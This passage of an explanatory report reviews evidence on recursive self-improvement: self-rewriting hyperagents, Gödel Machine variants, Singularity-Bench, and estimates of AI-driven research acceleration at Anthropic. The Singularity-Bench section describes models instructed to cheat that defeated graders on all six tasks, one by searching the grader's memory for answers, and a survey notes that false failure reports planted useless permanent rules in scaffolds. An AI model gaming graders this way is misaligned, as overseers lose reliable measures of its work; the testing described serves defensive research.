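The Darwin Gödel Machine treats self-improvement as a coding task, so it is hard to tell whether one of its agents has become a better designer or only a better programmer. Its procedure for choosing what to improve is also fixed. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made that procedure editable and used tasks other than coding. A hyperagent is a single program in which one part solves tasks and another part rewrites the program, including itself.

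The hyperagents practised on two tasks at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing reward functions for training a simulated robot. After 100 rounds, the median accuracy on unseen papers was 71%, and the robot score had risen from 0.060 to 0.372. When the original designer stayed in charge throughout, the accuracy was 0% and the robot score was 0.213.

The researchers then moved the evolved hyperagents to an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the designing part, let it rewrite the task-solving part for 50 rounds, and measured how much the best resulting agent improved on the starting agent. The table shows medians of five runs.

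| Designing part | Task-solving part at the start | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0 points |
| Original | Evolved | 10 points |
| Evolved | Original | 62 points |
| Evolved | Evolved | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit came from the evolved designer, which had never worked on mathematics. During the earlier runs, the hyperagents had added a record of past scores and notes on which changes had worked, and they consulted both in later rounds. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the two practice tasks showed no gain in the same test.

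This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a later agent can be better at improving agents. But the starting agents scored zero because their answers were in the wrong format, not because the underlying model could not grade. Part of the 63 points therefore came from fixing the format, though the original designer usually failed to do even that in 50 rounds.

The advantage also shrank over time. When the designing part could keep changing for 200 rounds, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experience saved work early on, as recursive gain requires, but it may not have raised the level the agents could eventually reach. Zhang and colleagues therefore say the results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

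An agent that rewrites its own improvement procedure can make it worse. In STOP, an earlier system that *Dalek (2026)* describes, an improvement program tried to improve its own code. Over successive rounds, its average performance rose with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. This pattern fits Hall's idea of a threshold for indefinite improvement, though the result covers only a few rounds of code editing.

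Even a better improver may run into diminishing returns. *MetaRSI / RSI2 (2026)* compares an improver with an updated version of itself. Given the same system and budget, the updated improver added 7.2 points to the average score and the original added 4.9. By the fifth round, they were adding 1.4 and 0.7 points, respectively. Their total gains were 26.2 and 20.7 points.

The updated improver was better throughout, but each system it produced was harder to improve than the last. The improver's gains were too small to offset the added difficulty, much as in the growth model where λ is smaller than β. Progress can therefore slow down even when a designer outperforms its predecessor from the same starting point.

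### Gains from a better procedure

Human researchers have also improved these loops. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent learned from one failure at a time. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) let an agent compare its failures on two different tasks, or its own attempt at a task with another agent's.

Comparisons help narrow down the cause of a failure. Suppose a failed task depends on eight parts of the scaffold and one of them is faulty. An agent that picks a part to repair at random has a one in eight chance of finding the fault. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, and the same fault caused both failures, picking from the shared parts raises the chance to one in two.

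The agents used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small open model. With 200 task evaluations and 24 rewrites, the new procedure raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a predecessor that used single failures, reached 77.9% with the same number of each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the new procedure raised the score from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 73.3%. Removing either kind of comparison from the new procedure cut its Polyglot score to between 74% and 80%.

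Without further changes, the scaffold developed on Polyglot also raised the score on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, from 16.7% to 26.7%. The predecessor's scaffold lowered the score from 16.7% to 13.3%. With the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro in place of Qwen, the new scaffold solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark.

These are among the largest gains from scaffold changes, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether the later agents were better designers. The lead over the predecessor came from a procedure that people wrote. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a fixed model can build a much better agent, but it does not show how much the agents contributed to improving the process itself.

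### The limit set by a fixed model

An agent that only rewrites its scaffold still depends on the same model. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint (2026)* expresses the limit as

V(z) ≤ V*(W)

where W stands for the model's fixed weights, z for any system the model can reach by rewriting its scaffold, and V for performance. The same limit applies to a team of copies with different prompts and tools. To go beyond it, the designer has to change the weights or the architecture.

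The inequality is an assumption of the analysis, and it does not show how far away the limit is. A scaffold can contain any program the model can write, so there may be much room for improvement. But the results on reasoning tests by Robeyns and colleagues suggest that there may be very little room when the model already does most of the work well.

Some published gains from new scaffolds may come from the extra computation they use. *Dalek* cites a 2026 comparison in which agents had the same feedback and the same amount of computation for running the model. Automatic scaffold evolution did not consistently beat simple ways of using more computation on each task, and the evolved scaffolds carried over to new tasks only to a limited extent.

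A lasting change can also preserve a mistake. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents (2026)*, a survey, mentions an experiment in which false reports of failures led to permanent rules in the scaffold in 15 of 60 runs. The agent has to work around these useless rules in later tasks.

### Building the parts of an AI system

Rewriting a scaffold is only a small part of AI development. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six larger tasks, from training a language model to running a cluster of machines. The agents started from minimal code, had 4 to 12 hours per task and could not use the internet. The study compared their results with those of established human-built systems on the same hardware.

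In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Mid-training is an extra training stage between the first and the last.

| Task and measure | Human-built system | Claude Opus 5.5 | Agents ahead of the human-built system, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training a language model (perplexity) | 14.17 | 12.77 | 4 |
| Mid-training a model before a fixed final stage (accuracy) | 17.5% | 31.9% | 3 |
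| Training a coding agent by reinforcement learning (tasks solved) | 53.9% | 53.3% | 0 |
| Running a large model for users (simulated income per processor-hour) | $8.18 | $11.52 | 2 |
| Writing a coding agent's scaffold (task score) | 0.438 | 0.468 | 1 |
| Managing a cluster that runs 28 models (service score) | 0.460 | 0.510 | 2 |

The overall score is the average of an agent's six results, each divided by the human-built system's result, with the perplexity ratio inverted. The human-built systems score 1 by definition. Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, scored 1.25, and the other ten agents averaged 0.60. GPT-6.1 Sol came second with 0.97.

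Much of the lead came from mid-training, where Opus 5.5's ratio was 1.82, compared with an average of 1.14 for its other five ratios. The final stage of training mostly taught models to give answers in the right format, and Opus 5.5 had already trained its model on complete solutions in that format. In pre-training, it chose a smaller model than the human-built recipe used and reached a lower perplexity with about half the computation.

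The human-built systems were mature, published tools and recipes that nobody had designed for these exact tests. Opus 5.5's result shows that an agent can match such systems over a wide range of work when it can design for one measured goal. It is not a direct comparison with what skilled people could build in 12 hours, because no team of engineers worked under the same time limit.

The models that the agents trained were also far weaker than the agents themselves. The three best pre-trained models had fewer than 1.5 billion parameters. The mid-training task used a model with about 1 billion, and the reinforcement learning task used one with 30 billion. The benchmark therefore measures skill at building AI systems. It does not test whether a successor surpasses its designer, so it provides no evidence for or against the ceiling premise for whole models. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that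 a full test of recursive self-improvement would need much more time and computation.

The scaffold task comes closest to comparing a designer with its successor. Opus 5.5, running inside Claude Code, wrote a new scaffold from scratch. When both scaffolds were tested with the same three models, the new one scored slightly higher. But its lead came from one extra success in six attempts at fixing bugs, and it did worse on another part of the test, writing fast code for graphics processors.

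The scaffold around an agent also affected how well it built AI systems. MiniMax M3 scored 0.61 in Claude Code and 0.22 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.49 in Claude Code and 0.70 in Codex. A failed task counts as zero, so one failure can change these averages considerably. Still, the differences suggest that changing the scaffold could make an agent a better designer without changing its model.

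Any such test must guard against cheating, because a loop that selects agents by score will also select tricks that raise the score. Zhou and colleagues instructed models to cheat and found successful attacks on all six tasks under a widely used testing framework. In one attack, the submitted program searched the grader's memory for the right answers. A stricter framework caught every attack in the selection they published.

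### Delegation while building

In the main tests, each agent worked alone. Zhou and colleagues also repeated one task, running a large model, with subagents available, so that an agent could delegate parts of the work to other instances. When two agents were allowed but not instructed to delegate, neither did. GPT-6.1 Sol repeatedly wrote itself reminders not to use subagents unless explicitly asked to.

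The researchers then required each agent to delegate at least five subtasks. Opus 5.5's income rose from $7.31 to $10.32 per processor-hour, while GPT-6.1 Sol's fell from $9.70 to $2.09. The cost of running the agents rose from $56 to $102 for Opus 5.5 and from $43 to $70 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

Opus 5.5 started six subagents and gave a graphics processor to each one that wrote or tested code for those processors, so it could try out its work. GPT-6.1 Sol started 18, gave them small pieces of the existing program to improve, and kept all the processors for itself. When working alone, it had replaced the program's basic design within the first hour, but with subagents it kept the old design after one of them advised against a rewrite. In the run with subagents, about 28% of its actions went into coordination, and it completed only 8 full-length tests of the system, compared with 21 when it worked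 alone.

A group of agents can do worse than one of its members because dividing a task too early commits the group to a design. Recursive Agent Optimization trained its agents to judge when to delegate, whereas here a prompt required them to delegate.

With only one run in each condition, Opus 5.5's improvement from $7.31 alone to $10.32 with subagents may be due as much to variation between runs as to delegation. The solo run that earned $7.31 stopped after 7.2 of its 12 hours. Another solo run, at a lower reasoning setting, earned $11.07 at a cost of $91, so it earned more and cost less than the run with subagents.

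## What AI companies' own development work shows

At an AI company, the designer is a combination of people, models and computers. Staff use the current model to help make the next one, which then takes over part of the work on its successor. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called this "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy" (quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*).

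Later Claude models have been far more capable than earlier ones. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes in March 2024. A year later, Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks. But no Claude model designed the next one alone, so these figures don't refute the ceiling premise for a single model. They are better evidence about the whole company, if the company with its new model counts as the successor of the company with its old one.

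In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer describes how an AI trained a small language model from scratch after a single prompt, then tested ways to improve it when asked. The new model was far weaker than the AI that designed it, but this is poor evidence of the AI's design skill, because a model's ability depends heavily on the scale of its training and an ordinary user gets very little computing power. Conitzer thinks that an AI with a company's resources might need only a few key algorithmic improvements to train a model more powerful than itself.

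### Savings that made no model abler

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. An automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Alexander Novikov and colleagues, who built it, reported two savings that bear on the no-gain argument. AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also found a 23% faster version of a matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

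Neither change made any model more capable. Both are real cases of the cheaper but equally able successor, and Gemini helped reduce the cost of training Gemini. However, the loop was weak compared with ordinary progress, which saves another 1% about every three days if algorithms become three times as efficient every year, the rate Genewein and colleagues use. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and said the feedback took months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

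Google can also use the saved computation for a larger training run. AlphaEvolve then helps produce a more capable successor, even though it didn't discover a method for making one. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) class AlphaEvolve with systems that modify algorithms or code. They treat recursive self-improvement as a separate category, which they considered still theoretical.

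### Code written and models improved

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code, not their value. OpenAI has also published an account of how its researchers use coding agents, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes 2026 as the year this use took off at OpenAI.

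Much of the extra output has little to do with building better models. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Probably nobody would have done it without Claude, so it greatly increased the amount of code produced but may not have made the next model arrive any sooner.

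Asking staff about their productivity avoids counting lines of code, but the answers are hard to interpret. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers and engineers, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold speed-up would mean the company would be equally well off if it had no AI but every technical employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The essay describes this as very unlikely.

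In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately. METR's own study of programmers found that AI sped up their work by only 1.04 to 1.2 times. According to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, METR thought these numbers were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might stop them from using it.

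### Many instances of an existing model

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much a company can get from copies of a model it already has. In September 2026, the company published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). If 40 agents worked continuously, the project took 440 agent-days, more than a year of work for one agent.

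A formal proof suits delegation because people can divide it into separate statements, and a proof checker lets agents build on one another's results without having to trust them.

The project was not self-improvement, because it produced a proof without changing the model's weights or how anyone trains or directs the model. Proving another theorem of the same difficulty would take about as many agent-days. The proof could still lead to an improvement if later agents reused its lemmas or Anthropic trained a successor on it, but the effect of those further steps would have to be measured separately.

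Agents have also done AI research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

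This is evidence that the agents are skilled at improving models, which matters for recursive self-improvement. But as in Singularity-Bench, the agents improved models much weaker than themselves, so the result isn't evidence for or against the ceiling premise. It would be relevant if the same methods worked on the agents' own successors, but an earlier project gives some reason for caution about assuming they would.

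In the earlier project, which Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on the problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

where the floor is the weak supervisor's own performance and the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment themselves, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The comparison was also uneven, since two people working full time for a week put in about 80 hours between them. And the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

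### How much faster one company improves its models

Evidence of progress has to come from when better models arrive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports what METR staff found during eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, when they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

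The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure falls to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

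The estimate also depends on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models can be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, on an otherwise unchanged trend. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, an AI Futures Project forecast, combined this guess with the doubling and concluded that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Two simple calculations both come close to that number. Taking 80% of the excess in METR's estimate of 1.9 gives

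1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

and taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.

The estimate surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. But the 1.7 depends on METR's 80%, so if the 80% is wrong, the 1.7 is too, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80%, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

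Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling the speed of researchers. Capability depends on both the efficiency of algorithms and the computation used in training. Let a be the growth rate of the first and h the growth rate of the second, so that the total is a + h. If the total doubles while h stays the same, a has to rise to

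2(a + h) − h = 2a + h

which is 2 + h/a times its old value. If h is half of a, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if the two are equal, three times as fast.

Researchers also need experiments to find better algorithms. If labour and experiments matter equally and the supply of experiments doesn't change, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling that rate takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour, then raises the figure to about ten times because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

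In this calculation, more labour means faster researchers, each living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people. Ten times the staff would still have to wait for each other's results, and a faster successor differs from an extra copy in the same way.

| What the figure compares | Ratio | Basis |
|---|---|---|
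| Code merged per engineer, spring 2026 and 2024 | 8 | Company records |
| Output with AI and without it, March 2026 | About 4 | Estimates by 130 staff |
| Researchers' speed with internal models and without AI | About 12 | Informal staff reports |
| Growth in capability scores after and before October 2025 | 1.9 | Benchmark results |
| The part of that acceleration due to AI | 1.7 | METR's estimate and its guess at AI's share |

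Anthropic's own statements were more guarded. In the public version of an August 2026 report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from a private version of the report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The estimates vary so widely that the difference matters little, except that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July.

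### The case for lossy self-improvement

A doubling might be the start of an explosion or a single step up to a faster but steady pace. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued for something like the second in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects. He accepts that models have become central to their own development, but he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect, because some of each gain is lost to friction before the next round.

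One source of friction is that agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together without harming what the model could already do. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues' results fit this view, since each of their ten failures came with a measure.

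Another is that extra agents add less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. The agents also resemble one another too closely to explore very different ideas. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speed-up when a share p of the work becomes k times as fast:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

If agents make 80% of research ten times as fast, research as a whole becomes 3.6 times as fast. Even if that 80% took no time, research would be only five times as fast, because people would still do the remaining 20% at the old speed. Decisions about money and computers also slow research, as companies are unlikely to let an AI run billions of dollars' worth of experiments unsupervised.

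Anthropic answers that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It also has some evidence that the remaining share of human work is shrinking. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged the model's choice better than the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments where people had chosen badly, the increase is more informative than either percentage.

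METR's assessment, eight months after Lambert's essay, is evidence against strong friction so far. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR compared the slopes of two periods, so the difference could reflect a one-time increase in the rate of progress. If the gains compound, the slope should keep rising, and a year of data on one company is too short to show whether it does.

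### Attributing the speed-up

Several inputs to AI development have been growing together for a decade. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar multiplies by about 1.5 each year and spending on computers by about 2.5. A company could therefore train with about 3.75 times as much computation each year as the year before, and get more capable models even if neither people nor AI systems improved the algorithms.

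METR is confident that training computation did not start growing faster, so it can't explain the acceleration. Computation for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more experiments to run. Counting that increase separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to

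(labour)^0.55 × (experiment computation)^0.45

In such a model, there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose that labour and experiment computation both rise tenfold, raising the rate of progress from 1 to 10. The extra labour alone would have raised the rate to 3.5, so labour could be credited with 28% of the gain. The extra computation alone would have raised it to 2.8, which is 20% of the gain, so labour could instead be credited with the remaining 80%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because each input makes the other more valuable. Likewise, there is no single correct way to divide credit between a researcher who picks a problem and a model that solves it.

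Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up, but the change seemed to come from reasoning models, which improve two to three times as fast as other models. People introduced that approach, but it depends partly on training data that models produce. Genewein and colleagues consider this a form of recursive improvement that is probably already under way. Benchmark scores don't show whether the useful data came from the previous model, customers or hired experts.

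A faster pace doesn't establish recursive gain either. Suppose an improvement used to take four months and now takes two, while the company uses three times as much labour and computation per month. Progress is twice as fast, but each improvement takes one and a half times as much of both as before.

One test that Anthropic repeats with every release holds more of these things constant. The company gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Mythos Preview is clearly the better designer on this task, and earlier Claude models helped to write the software behind Mythos Preview. But the task is only to speed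 up a small model's training, and the result doesn't show how much of Mythos Preview's skill came from its predecessors' work and how much from Anthropic's staff, computers and data.
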